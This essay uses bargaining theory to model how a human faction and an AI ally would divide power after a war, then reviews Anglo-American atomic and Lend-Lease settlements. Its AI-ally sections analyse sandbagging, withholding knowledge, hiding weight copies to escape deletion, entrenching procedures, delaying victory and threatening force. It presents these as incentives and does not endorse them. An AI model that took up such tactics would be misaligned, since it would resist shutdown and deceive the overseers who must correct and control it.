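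The alliance may switch from one rule to the other when the war ends. An AI ally that defected to the enemy could hardly return to ask for a better offer, so its wartime share is probably closer to 60 than to 80. After the war, a faction that can run the system itself will do so during the talks, which reduces the AI ally's share to 15. An AI ally that can run its own copies during the talks would get 70, so victory would strengthen its position.

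The choice of rule also affects who should own the assets. *Asset Ownership and Investment Incentives Revisited* (1999) shows this with a new version of Hart and Moore's yacht example. The skipper can spend 11 on studying charts, which raises the revenue from a cruise from 80 to 100. If the skipper owns the yacht and the partners separate, he earns 60 if he has studied the charts and 50 if he hasn't. If the chef owns the yacht, she can earn 50 alone. Whoever does not own it can earn 20.

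| Owner of the yacht | Skipper's gain from research, even split above fallbacks | Skipper's gain from research, outside option principle |
|---|---|---|
| Skipper | 70 − 55 = 15, so he does it | 60 − 50 = 10, so he does not |
| Chef | 35 − 25 = 10, so he does not | 50 − 30 = 20, so he does |

If the chef and the skipper split evenly whatever they gain beyond their fallbacks, the skipper should own the yacht, as Hart and Moore's theory predicts. Under the outside option principle, the chef should own it, because the chef then takes a fixed 50 and the skipper keeps everything extra that his research brings in. *Does Asset Ownership Always Motivate Managers?* also finds that assets that are useless apart should sometimes have separate owners, which contradicts the advice to give such assets a single owner.

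In the earlier example of wartime investment, neither side's fallback would be worth more than an equal split, so both would invest less and ownership would make no difference. After a victory that leaves the faction with the assets, its fallback of 70 is worth more than an equal split. If the AI ally then found improvements that raised the alliance's value from 100 to 120, the faction would still get 70 and the AI ally would keep the entire gain of 20. The AI ally would therefore have a strong reason to work hard, even though it had no assets.

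That conclusion fails if the faction can keep the improvements after a break-up. De Meza and Lockwood (2004), in *Spillovers, investment incentives and the property rights theory of the firm*, show that the reversal need not occur when an owner keeps part of the other side's investment. In the yacht example, suppose the skipper's work can also include altering the keel, which would bring his total cost to 16 and add 10 to what the yacht's owner could earn alone. If the chef owns the yacht, her fallback rises to 60, so the skipper gains only 10 and does not alter the keel. If he owns it, he gains 20 and does the work.

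Much of what an AI ally learns ends up in weights and records that the faction may hold, so the faction would probably keep much of the benefit if the two separated. If the improvements worth 20 also raised the faction's fallback from 70 to 85, the AI ally would keep only 5 of the 20. De Meza and Lockwood's reversal therefore matters most when the faction holds the assets but needs the AI ally's help to use what it has learned.

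### What strengthens each side

If the two parties split evenly whatever exceeds their combined fallbacks, a party gains 5 by either raising its own fallback by 10 or lowering its partner's by 10. It can therefore gain from damaging its partner's alternatives, even though this adds nothing to the 100 being divided. For example, a victorious faction might press neutral countries not to host the AI ally, and the AI ally might let the faction's manual procedures fall out of use.

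If the AI ally holds copies and compute, the faction gets 30, but it could increase that share. A substitute model worth 40 would raise it to 45. A saved copy from early in the war could do the same if it worked well enough without the later tuning. An off switch that reached every copy would reduce the AI ally's fallback to zero and raise the faction's share to 55. With both the substitute and the switch, the faction would get 70.

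An off switch is worth more than a mediocre substitute in these figures, but it doesn't keep the faction's systems running. A faction that used it without a substitute would be left with 10. Under the outside option principle, the faction would get 50 with or without these measures, and would get more only if it had a substitute worth more than 50.

Mohseni shows that when an AI can get what it needs from any of several identical human groups, each group receives only what it would get without a deal, however badly the AI needs the input. The same reasoning should apply to a faction that can choose among several equally good models. Several copies of one model may not give the faction that choice, since they could all refuse together, as the Fisher brothers did.

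The AI ally's bargaining power comes from what the faction would lose without it, which is not the same as its capability. In Mohseni's model, an AI that doesn't care about people starts with all the resources and gives up a share only to keep people's help or to avoid the harm they could do. If it can produce 85% of its output without them, their help is worth at most 15% of the resources. If they could also destroy 15% of its potential output, it would give up as much as 30% to prevent a break-up. A more capable AI produces more both with and without their help, so the 15% for help stays the same unless its dependence on them changes. The 15% for avoiding harm shrinks as capability grows, because the same damage is a smaller fraction of what the AI could produce.

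In the alliance, the positions may be reversed, with the faction holding the resources and the AI ally offering help. Perhaps only the AI ally knows how it got into the rival's networks, or which of hundreds of improvised supply arrangements keep the cities fed. If lacking that knowledge reduced what the faction could get alone from 70 to 40, the AI ally's share would double from 15 to 30. The AI ally would lose this advantage once it had explained everything, so it would have a reason to explain slowly.

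Withholding effort has a similar effect. If the faction holds the weights but the copies do only half the work unless the AI ally consents, the faction's fallback drops from 70 to 35. The AI ally's share then rises from 15 to 32.5, or from 30 to 50 under the outside option principle.

### Can a model hold back its effort?

Sandbagging is deliberate underperformance in a test. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which tests models for it, notes that the purpose is often to avoid further oversight or intervention. Recent evaluations show that models can sandbag, but in much of the evidence, researchers had given the models a reason or an instruction to do so.

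*Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) describes two of the earlier experiments. In one, researchers told a model to answer wrongly if the right answer might reveal dangerous information, and it did. In the other, a model had the goal of advancing mathematical research and learned that nobody would deploy it if it answered more than half the questions correctly. It scored lower than it did without that warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform.

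A test in *Propensities Please* (2026) comes closer to the AI ally's position after a war. The instructions gave the model the goal of helping as many users as possible and told it that if it scored high on a test of dangerous abilities, its developers would modify it so that it could no longer pursue that goal. They also told it to underperform covertly on such tests. The paper concludes that a model might hold back when it believes oversight works. Because the instructions supplied both the goal and the plan, the test is better evidence that a model can hold back than that it is inclined to.

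Mohseni's model suggests why a capable AI might hide its ability without being told to. Suppose evaluators would stop a highly capable AI if they recognised it, and such systems are not too common. The AI then hides its ability whenever it loses less by hiding than the value of continuing multiplied by the chance of escaping detection. If continuing is worth 50 to it and the tests catch 40% of concealment, it hides as long as it loses less than 30 by doing so. This holds for well-meaning systems as well as hostile ones, so a faction that caught its ally hiding an ability could not conclude that the ally meant harm.

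How well models can underperform on purpose depends on the task. *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026) finds that models respond to hints about the consequences of a test result, but much less when they write code. Some wrote in their reasoning that they intended to underperform and then produced correct programs. A faction that mainly needs software may therefore face less risk of deliberate underperformance than one that needs strategic advice.

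Small models may not be able to fake poor performance well. *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026) borrows a method that neuropsychologists use to detect faked memory loss. Someone who doesn't know the answers to a multiple-choice test scores about as well as a guesser, so someone who scores clearly worse must know the right answers and be avoiding them. Small models told to underperform did not score clearly worse than a guesser in any of 12 comparisons. *Option-Order Randomisation Reveals a Distributional Position Attractor in Prompted Sandbagging* (2026) reports that one of them, Llama-3-8B, instead favoured particular positions in the list, choosing option E or F in about 58% of its answers. This is weak evidence about a system good enough to decide a war, and the method would miss any model that deliberately scored at the level of a guesser.

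*Propensities Please* points out that underperformance is hard to detect when nobody knows what the model can do. A faction would be better placed to detect it, because it has watched its AI ally work under pressure for two years. If a planning task took an hour during the war and takes a day afterwards, the staff will ask why. But the faction would have no such record for peacetime work that the ally has never done.

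Secret underperformance also differs from hold-up in that it wins no concessions. The faction will not offer an AI ally better terms for doing more unless it knows that the ally could do more. Hiding an ability may still save the ally from retraining or closer supervision.

### Would the two sides settle peacefully?

All the figures so far rest on property-rights theory's assumption that the two sides reach a deal without wasting anything. States often fail to settle even though war destroys part of what they are fighting over, so political scientists have had to explain why bargaining breaks down.

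Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, argues that one of the two main reasons rational leaders might fight is that each side knows things about its own strength that it has reason to hide or exaggerate. In 1904, Russian leaders were almost certain that they could defeat Japan, while the Japanese chief of staff put the odds at about even. Japan knew more about both armies but could not prove it without revealing how it planned to win. An AI ally that has concealed an ability would face the same difficulty.

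Goldstein argues in *Will AI and Humanity Go to War?* that such disagreements are especially likely between humans and AI. Tests measure AI abilities poorly, there is no earlier war to learn from, and many people may assume that an AI will always obey. Fighting on the same side should correct some of these errors, but how well the ally fought the rival may be a poor guide to how well it would fight the faction.

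The other reason applies even when both sides know everything. A party that is about to become stronger cannot credibly promise not to use its new strength, so its partner may act before the balance shifts. According to Fearon, a declining state attacks because it fears "the peace it will have to accept" later, even if it never expects to be attacked. German leaders in 1914 feared the growth of Russian power. Russia might have gained by promising restraint in the Balkans, but Fearon thinks the promise would have been too obviously unenforceable to be worth making.

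*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell 2006) derives the general result that bargaining fails when the shift in power is larger than the surplus the two sides would gain by agreeing. The victory example can meet this condition. Suppose the war will last one more year, only the first two years of peace matter, and the AI ally could secure 60 in each of the three years by changing sides now, for a total of 180.

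To keep the AI ally, the faction could offer at most the whole 100 this year. In each of the two years of peace, the faction could get 70 on its own, so nobody would believe a promise to leave the AI ally more than 30. The best credible offer is therefore 100 + 30 + 30 = 160, which is too low, so the AI ally changes sides. The alliance would have produced 300, and both sides would have preferred to keep it and divide that total, with 190 for the AI ally and 110 for the faction. In Powell's terms, the faction's fallback rises by 140, while the surplus from agreeing is only 120.

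A faction at war could not hand over the whole 100, since it needs most of its resources to fight. But the example may overstate the appeal of changing sides, because the rival's promises would be no more reliable once it had won. If the rival cut the AI ally to 15 a year in peacetime, changing sides would bring 60 + 15 + 15 = 90. Staying loyal at the shares calculated earlier would bring 80 + 15 + 15 = 110.

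An AI ally that expects to weaken may do better by staying and preparing for the peace. It could place copies on machines abroad, or arrange the faction's systems so that nobody else can run them. It could also let the war continue. It receives 80 a year during the fighting and 15 afterwards, so it gains from every delay that does not risk defeat. Recommending the more cautious of two reasonable plans might be enough to cause a delay, without betraying anyone. The incentive follows from the figures, but no study shows an AI doing this in a war.

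Powell's *Commitment Problems and Shifting Power as a Cause of Conflict* connects this problem to hold-up. In an ordinary case of hold-up, a party in power has 100 to spend this year and can invest 20 to raise next year's total from 100 to 150. Whoever is in power next year takes everything. If the party has a 30% chance of staying in power, it expects to gain only 15 from investing 20, so it does not invest.

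With a 60% chance of staying in power, the party expects to gain 30 and invests. But if investing reduces that chance to 40%, the party expects 80 + 0.4 × 150 = 140 with the investment and 100 + 0.6 × 100 = 160 without it, so it refuses. Winning the war may be such an investment for the AI ally, because victory increases what the alliance can enjoy but reduces the AI ally's power to claim a share.

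Powell's best statistical evidence comes from peaceful politics. Rui de Figueiredo and Richard Vanden Bergh found that Democrats in American states who expected to lose control soon were more likely to pass laws that made policies hard to reverse. An AI ally that wrote its own procedures into the faction's command system would do something similar. Powell warns that this evidence has limited relevance where institutions are weak, as they may be after a war.

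The faction could also be the side that expects to weaken. Goldstein expects AI systems to gain power quickly from more data and compute, from abilities that appear suddenly, and from AI that improves AI. In Mohseni's model, people halt a system's development if they expect the later bargain to leave them worse off, even when a credible promise would make both sides better off. A faction that needs its AI ally to win cannot halt the ally's development during the war. Its best chance to do so comes just after victory, before the system grows stronger, and an AI ally that foresees this has another reason to act sooner.

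### How likely is a breakdown?

Some political scientists doubt that shifts in power cause wars on their own. Chadefaux (2011) shows in *Bargaining over power* that such shifts never lead to war when both sides have full information and can bargain over the sources of power. States make bargains of this kind when they create demilitarised zones or abandon weapons programmes. Similarly, a faction could exchange its ally's help in finishing the war for an agreement to leave that ally some machines afterwards.

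This works best when the parties can transfer power in small steps. Compute is easy to divide, since the faction could hand over one rack of chips at a time. The off switch is harder to divide. Goldstein observes that agreeing to it shifts power, because an AI that accepts the switch becomes weaker in every later negotiation. Fearon gives a similar example from 1939, when Finland refused to cede a few small islands to the Soviet Union, partly because it feared that Stalin would use them to demand more.

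Secrecy also makes agreement harder. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War?*, Monteiro summarises his work with Alexandre Debs on states that invest in weapons to become stronger. A state does not make an investment that everyone can see, because it expects to provoke an attack. Preventive war therefore requires uncertainty about whether the state is investing. A copy of the weights is much easier to hide than a new data centre, so a faction may worry more about suspected copies than about known machines.

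Historical evidence cannot settle how often these fears lead to war. *Shifting Power, Commitment Problems, and Preventive War* explains that a statistical test needs a measure of what leaders expected, but the usual data record only how power actually changed. *Collective Deterrence in the Shadow of Shifting Power* studies coalitions that won a war together, which is closer to the situation of the faction and the AI ally. Former partners were more likely to fight each other when power shifted between them, but only if the defeated side was not too powerful.

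A common enemy that survives the war could therefore keep the alliance together. If it is still strong enough to offer the AI ally a deal and threaten the faction, the fallbacks after the war might be 30 for the AI ally and 40 for the faction, instead of 0 and 70. The AI ally would then receive 45 instead of 15, so it would have less reason to fear an incomplete victory than a total one.

Outsiders may also act before the war ends. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) considers how the United States could reassure adversaries who fear that it will gain a decisive advantage from AI and use it against them. Adversaries who are confident that this will happen may prefer to fight early, and a promise of restraint is hard to make credible. A faction close to victory with an AI ally might face the same reaction from its neighbours.

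### When either side can destroy the other

In the examples so far, the worst outcome has been a separation. If the AI ally can use force, its fallback becomes its expected payoff from fighting. Suppose the faction holds the assets after the war, but the AI ally has a 40% chance of seizing copies and machines, and the attempt would reduce each side's payoff by 6. Before that reduction, success would give the AI ally 50 and the faction 10, as in the earlier example, and failure would leave them with 0 and 70. The AI ally can then expect 0.4 × 50 − 6 = 14 from fighting, and the faction can expect 0.6 × 70 + 0.4 × 10 − 6 = 40. If the two sides evenly split what an agreement adds to these fallbacks, the AI ally gets 37 instead of 15, even if it never attacks.

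But force is a poor basis for an alliance. Mohseni notes that when one side tolerates the other only because of the harm the other could do, the relationship no longer benefits both, since the threatened side would be better off alone. The faction would therefore keep looking for a safe way to remove its ally.

The danger increases if whoever strikes first is likely to win. Fearon compares this to two gunslingers who both prefer peace to a gunfight, but would each most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose the winner of a fight takes 100, each side loses 10 by fighting, and whoever attacks first wins 80% of the time. Each side expects 70 from a surprise attack, so each needs at least 70 to keep the peace, and no division of 100 can give both sides that much. If attacking first gave only a 55% chance of winning, any division that gave each side at least 45 would keep the peace.

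In Klein's account of business contracts, the value of future dealings discourages bad behaviour. That protection disappears when the first betrayal may be final, because the victim cannot retaliate later. Fearon thinks that such extreme cases are rare among states and that the advantage of striking first usually only makes agreement harder. This may be less reassuring for an AI ally, because armies take days or weeks to mobilise, while a faction that controlled every copy of the AI might delete it in minutes.

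*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* (2026) models a choice of this kind as a game in which humans either trust an AI or try to shut it down, and the AI either cooperates or fights. If the AI would gain by fighting humans who trust it, the only stable outcome is that the humans try to shut it down and it fights back, although both would prefer peaceful cooperation. Neither player can offer the other a better deal, so the game describes what happens after bargaining has failed.

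Bargaining may also fail because the AI ally has too little to offer, like the manager in Hart's example who cannot afford to buy out an investor. Suppose that deleting the AI ally would leave the faction with 70, plus freedom from the risk of betrayal, which it values at 40, for a total of 110. Keeping the AI ally would give the faction only 100, even if the AI ally worked for nothing. The faction therefore deletes it, even if the AI ally values survival at 60 and keeping it would have made the two better off in total.

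The AI ally's response depends on its goals. If it doesn't mind deletion, it has no reason to resist or to make concessions to avoid it. If it does mind, it may try to hide a copy where the faction cannot reach it. This would make deletion less final and reduce what the faction gains by striking first, but the faction could never again be sure that it had removed its ally. If the faction instead stored the weights and could credibly promise to run them again, switching the system off would be closer to imprisonment than to death, and the AI ally would have less reason to fight.

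## Who kept shared assets after earlier wartime alliances?

States and firms have had to divide shared assets after past wars, and their settlements are a check on the invented figures used so far. The closest precedent is the Anglo-American project to build an atomic bomb. The two countries pooled a new technology to beat a common enemy, and within a year of victory they were quarrelling over who could use it. Neither partner was an AI system and neither threatened force, so the case is more relevant to ownership and bargaining than to the risk of a fight.

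### How Britain came to depend on American plants

Britain was at first ahead of the United States in atomic bomb research. According to Brown's *Historic Barriers to Anglo-American Nuclear Cooperation*, two émigré physicists in Birmingham worked out in 1940 that a moderate amount of enriched uranium would make a powerful bomb. By September 1941 Britain had become the first state to decide to build one. When President Roosevelt proposed a joint project, the British showed no enthusiasm, partly because they thought they were ahead. A year later the American effort had grown into the Manhattan Project, while Britain could not find the steel or skilled workers for even a pilot plant. Sir John Anderson, the minister in charge, called the British research "a dwindling asset".

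Lord Cherwell, Churchill's scientific adviser, warned him in 1941 against relying on another country's uranium enrichment plant, because whoever owned one could dictate terms to the rest of the world. However much Cherwell trusted his neighbour, he was "very much averse to putting myself completely at his mercy". Two years later Churchill had no better option than to give up Britain's own wartime programme and send its scientists to join the American one.

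Roosevelt and Churchill set the terms of their countries' atomic cooperation in Quebec on 19 August 1943. Under the *Quebec Agreement* (Atomic Archive, 1943), neither country would use the bomb against the other, and each needed the other's consent to use it against anyone else or to pass on information about it. A Combined Policy Committee of three Americans, two Britons and a Canadian would allocate scarce materials and settle questions of interpretation.

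Two other clauses mattered more after the war. Under the first, Britain would receive any post-war industrial or commercial advantages "on terms to be specified by the President", because the United States was paying for the plants. Churchill disclaimed any interest beyond what the President considered fair. The clause comes close to assigning a residual control right in writing, since it leaves the terms open and names the person who will decide them.

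The second dealt with information. The partners would share scientific research fully, but they would share information about the design and operation of large plants only under special arrangements that helped to finish the bomb "at the earliest moment". That reason for sharing ended once the bomb existed, and the agreement did not say whether Britain could have the plant designs afterwards.

Churchill tried to fill the gap in September 1944, when he and Roosevelt initialled a note at Roosevelt's home in Hyde Park. It promised full collaboration, for military and commercial purposes, after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement". The wording gave Britain a veto over any American exit, but Brown reports that Roosevelt never told any member of his government about the note. After his death in April 1945, the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy and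 had to ask the British for one. In *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*, Churchill enclosed a photograph of the note, which an officer had flown out to him.

By the time Japan surrendered, Roosevelt was dead and Churchill had lost an election, so neither of the men who made the promises was still in office to keep them.

### What "full and effective cooperation" meant

The new leaders, Harry Truman and Clement Attlee, met in Washington in November 1945 with the Canadian prime minister and signed a memorandum calling for "full and effective cooperation" on atomic energy. Within months they disagreed about what it meant. A State Department official, Arneson, later set out the dispute for his colleagues in *Background Information re United States-United Kingdom Atomic Energy Relations*.

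Britain had decided to build large reactors to make plutonium and wanted American help with the engineering. Attlee argued that Britain had voluntarily given up its atomic work at home during the war and was now entitled to information that would help it catch up. He was complaining as a partner whose investment had gone into a plant that someone else owned. Truman answered that nobody had told him the memorandum obliged the United States to help design and run such plants, and that he had not signed it with that understanding. He thought its wording covered only basic science.

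Truman may well have been sincere. But his officials had earlier drafted a replacement for the Quebec Agreement under which the three countries would exchange the information each needed for its programme. They drew back when they realised that the United Nations Charter would require them to register a new agreement, and that publicity might upset talks on international control of atomic weapons. When the British suggested recording the new terms in the committee's minutes instead, the Americans replied that this would need registering too, and the Canadian member agreed. According to Truman's account, reprinted in Papers Past's *Control of Atomic Weapons*, the committee reached deadlock on 15 April 1946. Acheson (1946) reported in *Memorandum by the Acting Secretary of State (Acheson) to President Truman* that Attlee had meanwhile asked the Canadian prime minister to take a strong line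 on the disputed phrase.

In August 1946 Truman signed the Atomic Energy Act, often called the McMahon Act. It restricted civilian as well as military information, and passing on restricted data could carry the death penalty. From then on, American officials who wanted to help Britain had to find a legal way around it.

Truman refused to share plant designs in the spring of 1946, before the Act became law, so the Act did not cause his refusal. But it made the refusal much harder to reverse.

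In June 1947 Ernest Bevin, the British foreign secretary, told the American ambassador that people in London believed the United States had not observed the arrangements made at Quebec and Hyde Park (Douglas 1947, *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Douglas) to the Secretary of State*).

### Britain's half of the ore

The American plants needed uranium, and most of it came from the Belgian Congo. During the war the partners had set up a joint trust to buy it. According to State Department records, General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, told the Combined Policy Committee that the trust was trying to secure exclusive control of all deposits worldwide. The United States therefore could not outbid Britain for the ore without breaking up an arrangement that also kept others from getting it.

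In July 1946 the American and British governments agreed, as a temporary measure, to split new ore supplies equally. Britain had no large reactors yet, so its half piled up in storage. According to *Atomic Shield*, Hewlett and Duncan's official history of the US Atomic Energy Commission, the American plants could run at only a fraction of their capacity without the British stocks and the British share of Congo ore.

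Britain now had a hold over an American sunk investment, because enrichment plants and plutonium reactors are useless without uranium, much as weights are useless without compute. Britain also had influence in Belgium, which controlled the Congo mines, and in South Africa, which looked like the main future source. Hewlett and Duncan recount that in early 1947 the British diplomat Roger Makins told Dean Acheson of the State Department that, to London, the United States seemed happy to share when it needed ore but held back the technical information Britain wanted.

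Congress learned of this only in May 1947, when officials briefed its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy. Two leading senators, Bourke Hickenlooper and Arthur Vandenberg, were outraged that Britain received half the ore and held a veto over the American bomb. They wanted Britain to give up its share of the ore in return for financial aid. Britain was nearly bankrupt, so this demand would have been hard to resist.

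The administration declined to tie aid to uranium. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the American Members* (1947) record the argument of Robert Lovett, the acting secretary of state, that no British government could surrender so important an asset for a sum that would barely affect its financial crisis. He also noted that South Africa was outside the aid programme and had its own gold and dollars, and that Belgium already had a contract. Tying aid to uranium would therefore anger Europe and yield little ore. George Kennan, the department's head of planning, added that the negotiations should produce lasting confidence, not a one-time deal.

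Lovett did not keep the two matters entirely apart, though. When he opened talks with the British and Canadians on 10 December 1947, he said a settlement was urgent because Congress was taking an interest in foreign aid and might intervene if the three governments did not reach one. He made no threat himself, but the British could see that holding on to the ore might put their aid at risk, even if no official in the room wanted that.

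The two sides argued over allocation for two days. The Americans proposed that each country hold reserves that would last equally long, which favoured them because their plants were already running. The British negotiators had authority to allocate only the coming year's production, and wanted all the stocks in Britain to stay there. They flew home for instructions, and their government gave way.

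Under the settlement of 7 January 1948, the United States received all the Congo ore for 1948 and 1949. It could also draw on the British stockpile if that ore was not enough to run its plants at the lower of two planned levels. The Quebec Agreement lapsed, which ended Britain's veto over use of the bomb. In return, Britain gained access to information in nine areas, including health and safety, extraction chemistry and the design of some power reactors, so far as each country's law allowed. Edmund Gullion, an American official, proposed calling the arrangement a *modus vivendi*. His British and Canadian colleagues objected that the term usually described adversaries forced by circumstances to get along, but Gullion privately thought it was accurate.

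The bargain favoured the Americans because they could release information topic by topic and stop when they liked, whereas ore was gone once shipped. They did so within months. In the summer of 1948 the Commission authorised Cyril Smith, an American metallurgist travelling to Britain, to discuss the "basic metallurgy of plutonium" with British scientists. Plutonium was a possible reactor fuel as well as a bomb material. Lewis Strauss, a commissioner who distrusted the whole exchange, saw the letter about Smith's visit on 12 August and urged the acting chairman to stop him. The acting chairman then tried to reach Smith by transatlantic telephone and by cable. The same morning, Hickenlooper and Vandenberg were in the defence secretary's office, complaining that the exchange had grown beyond recognition.

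Britain had kept its side of the bargain. Lovett observed in July 1948 that it was honouring the ore allocation, which Hewlett and Duncan call "all-important". He also said he had heard that British technical information was valuable. Some years later, Arneson reported that the United States had consistently received most of the available ore, that British stocks had fallen to the level needed for current operations, and that the United States had shared less information than the British wanted.

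### What Britain could not lose

Britain built its own bomb anyway. Ministers approved the programme at a secret meeting in January 1947, where Bevin argued that the country could not accept an American monopoly. Britain tested a plutonium device in October 1952.

British scientists kept the knowledge they had gained even after the Americans shut them out of the plants. In 1948 most of the commissioners recognised that Britain had learned enough during the war to mount a weapons programme alone. Makins, on the British side, had told Acheson that American data would save time, money and effort but was not indispensable. Exclusion therefore delayed Britain by years and made it spend money it could hardly spare, but Britain could still proceed alone.

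Full cooperation returned only in 1958, with the Mutual Defence Agreement. By then Britain had bombers armed with its own weapons and had tested a hydrogen bomb. In the bargaining model, Britain got better terms because its fallback had improved. Brown gives more weight to a change in American needs. The Soviet satellite launches of autumn 1957 made the American defence establishment feel suddenly vulnerable, and Prime Minister Harold Macmillan used the moment to propose pooling the two countries' efforts. This suggests that a new common enemy can make former allies depend on each other again. Both explanations fit, and one case is not enough to choose between them.

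### Was this a hold-up?

Only part of this episode fits the definition of hold-up. In 1946 the United States shut Britain out but demanded nothing from it. It demanded better terms in 1947, when it wanted the ore and an end to the veto, and the information it was withholding was one of the few things it could offer in exchange. Britain also gave up less in 1943 than Attlee implied. It could not build a pilot plant, so it was not giving up a bomb of its own, at least not one that would have been ready during the war. Its weak fallback explains why it accepted such a one-sided clause on commercial rights.

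Fear of espionage is a rival explanation for the limits on exchange. A Soviet spy network in Canada was discovered shortly before the Washington meeting of 1945 and became public in February 1946, while Congress was working on the McMahon bill. The bill had at first offered some prospect of scientific exchange, but its section on the "Dissemination of Information" soon became one on the "Control of Information". Later cases did even more harm. Klaus Fuchs, who had worked at Los Alamos and then led theoretical physics at Britain's atomic research centre, confessed in early 1950, which ended what was left of the 1948 arrangement. Donald Maclean, the diplomat who had told the Americans about the British weapons programme, defected to Moscow in 1951. The fear of leaks was well founded, and it would have restricted the exchange even if nobody had wanted to exploit Britain.

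American officers also objected that plants in the British Isles would be too exposed in a future war, and as late as 1948 some of them hoped to persuade the British to make their bombs in Canada.

Secrecy also weakened the wartime promises, because a legislature is poorly constrained by promises it has never heard of. Congress passed the 1946 Act without knowing of the promises made at Quebec and Hyde Park, so most of the legislators who broke them cannot have meant to. The British public was no better informed. The treaty record in UK Parliament's *Articles of agreement governing collaboration* (1943) shows that the government published the Quebec text only in 1954.

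*Atoms, Pounds and Poor Relations*, a study of the years from 1941 to 1946, argues that the wartime closeness was an illusion, and that the two countries lost the shared interests that had made collaboration possible once the war ended. That seems largely right, but it conflicts with the hold-up account less than it appears to, because property-rights theory already assumes that partners' interests will diverge. The theory also predicts that the partner holding the assets will then get its way, as the country that held the plants mostly did.

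If the same pattern held in the scenario, a private understanding between a faction's war leader and an AI ally would be worth little to the ally once that leader was gone. Knowledge would protect each side better, because the faction's officers and any surviving copy of the AI ally would keep what they had learned from each other.

### Lend-Lease and the ships that stayed away

In the atomic project, the Americans had both legal title to the plants and possession of them. Under Lend-Lease, the programme through which the United States supplied its allies from March 1941, they often had a legal claim to equipment that their allies held. The master agreements with Britain (February 1942) and the Soviet Union (June 1942) contained nearly the same clause, which required the recipient to return, at the end of the emergency, whatever had survived and the President judged useful to the United States.

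One clause therefore applied to two very different partners, which makes it a rough test of what such a right is worth without possession.

| | Britain | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| Value of aid received | About $31 billion, including the empire | About $11 billion |
| Date of the first financial settlement | December 1945 | October 1972 |
| Sum agreed | $650 million | $722 million |
| What else the recipient was seeking | A loan of $3.75 billion | Normal trade terms |

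Britain settled its Lend-Lease account for $650 million within four months of Japan's surrender. Its economy had depended on Lend-Lease, which Truman stopped abruptly in August 1945. The sum covered leftover supplies, surplus property and goods already on their way, minus what Britain had supplied in return. The United States reserved the right to recall equipment held by the British armed forces but said it did not generally intend to exercise that right. It had more than enough equipment of its own.

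The United States could set terms for its loan because Britain needed dollars, and its claim to used lorries and aircraft had little to do with it. Britain had to promise, among other things, to let foreigners convert the sterling they earned in current trade into dollars within a year of the loan taking effect. It did so in July 1947, lost dollars at an alarming rate, and suspended convertibility after five weeks. It made the last payment on the debt in December 2006.

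The Soviet Union needed less from the United States and was slower to comply. The United States had transferred 585 naval vessels to it, and in May 1947 the US Navy wanted 480 of them back. The Soviet navy returned 27 frigates in Japan in October and November 1949, four years after the war, and the US Navy put several of them back into service for the Korean War. The Soviet Union kept the last American icebreakers until 1951, and talks over smaller craft continued for years after that.

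The argument over money lasted longer. In 1951 the United States asked for $800 million and the Soviet Union offered $300 million. They agreed on $722 million in 1972, when the Soviet government also hoped for better access to American trade. The Soviet Union paid $48 million, then stopped after Congress attached emigration conditions to those trade terms. In 1990 the two governments agreed on a new figure of $674 million, payable by 2030.

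American title had some value, since the United States got the frigates back and the debt remained. But nobody could enforce that title, and Soviet payments started and stopped with the prospect of trade. AI weights would be harder to recover than ships, because a partner could return one copy and keep another.

### The factories the government owned

Under the Defense Plant Corporation, by contrast, the government kept title to factories and private firms ran them. The US government set up the corporation in August 1940 because manufacturers did not want to pay for war plants that might be useless in peacetime. Public ownership spared them this risk, which is typical of relationship-specific investments. The corporation put roughly $7 billion into some 2,300 projects, from aircraft factories to pipelines. It leased most of them to their operators, often for a nominal rent, and many leases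 included an option to buy after the war at a price based on cost less depreciation.

An option of this kind fills in part of an incomplete contract by setting in advance the most the firm will have to pay for the plant. The government then cannot raise the price once the firm has trained its workers there. The option doesn't protect the government in the same way, because a firm that expects to be the only serious buyer can let it lapse and bid less.

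After the war, the US government sold wartime assets for very different shares of what they had cost. The Geneva steelworks in Utah cost the government about $200 million. United States Steel, which had built and run it during the war, bought it in 1946 for $47.5 million, less than a quarter of the cost. The Big Inch and Little Big Inch pipelines, which had carried oil from Texas to the east coast, cost about $146 million. Texas Eastern, a new company that wanted them for natural gas, paid $143 million at auction in 1947.

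Other bidders wanted the steelworks too, so a lack of competition does not fully explain its low price. The plant was built inland for safety and designed to make plate for ships, and a peacetime owner had to convert it. The pipelines already ran to cities that would buy gas. The difference in price matches the difference in how specialized the assets were for wartime use, although two sales prove little about 2,300 projects.

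The government used its ownership of aluminium plants to choose the industry's market structure as well as the plants' buyers. Alcoa had been the only American producer of new aluminium before the war, and it operated most of the government's plants during the war. Officials sold or leased those plants to Reynolds and Kaiser rather than let Alcoa keep them. By 1950 Alcoa had about 51% of the country's capacity, Reynolds 31% and Kaiser 18%.

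Ownership alone was not enough to achieve this. A large alumina plant in Arkansas used processes that Alcoa had patented, and no rival could safely take it over without a licence. Alcoa granted a free licence in January 1946, while it was defending an antitrust case and had reason to cooperate. A faction that owned its data centres could hand them to a new developer after the war, but the new developer would need the old developer's weights, or a good substitute, to make much use of them. The faction would also need a way to put pressure on the old developer, as the court case did on Alcoa in 1946.

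### Cooley and Spruyt on bases and borrowed territory

The political scientists Alexander Cooley and Hendrik Spruyt have applied the theory of incomplete contracts to states. Their book *Contracting States* (2009) covers agreements in which one government gives another some of its sovereign powers, such as the use of a port or an airfield, without settling everything in advance. They distinguish the right to use an asset from the residual right to control it. When a country leases a naval base from a host that retains sovereignty, the tenant has the right to use the base and the host has the residual right to control it.

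Cooley and Spruyt expect states to leave such agreements incomplete when they cannot foresee what they will need or cannot agree on a permanent division. An incomplete agreement lets them end a dispute now and postpone the hardest part. The drawback is that the holder of the residual rights should gain bargaining power at renegotiation, because the user will by then have invested in the site. Whether the arrangement lasts should depend on how credible each side can make its promises.

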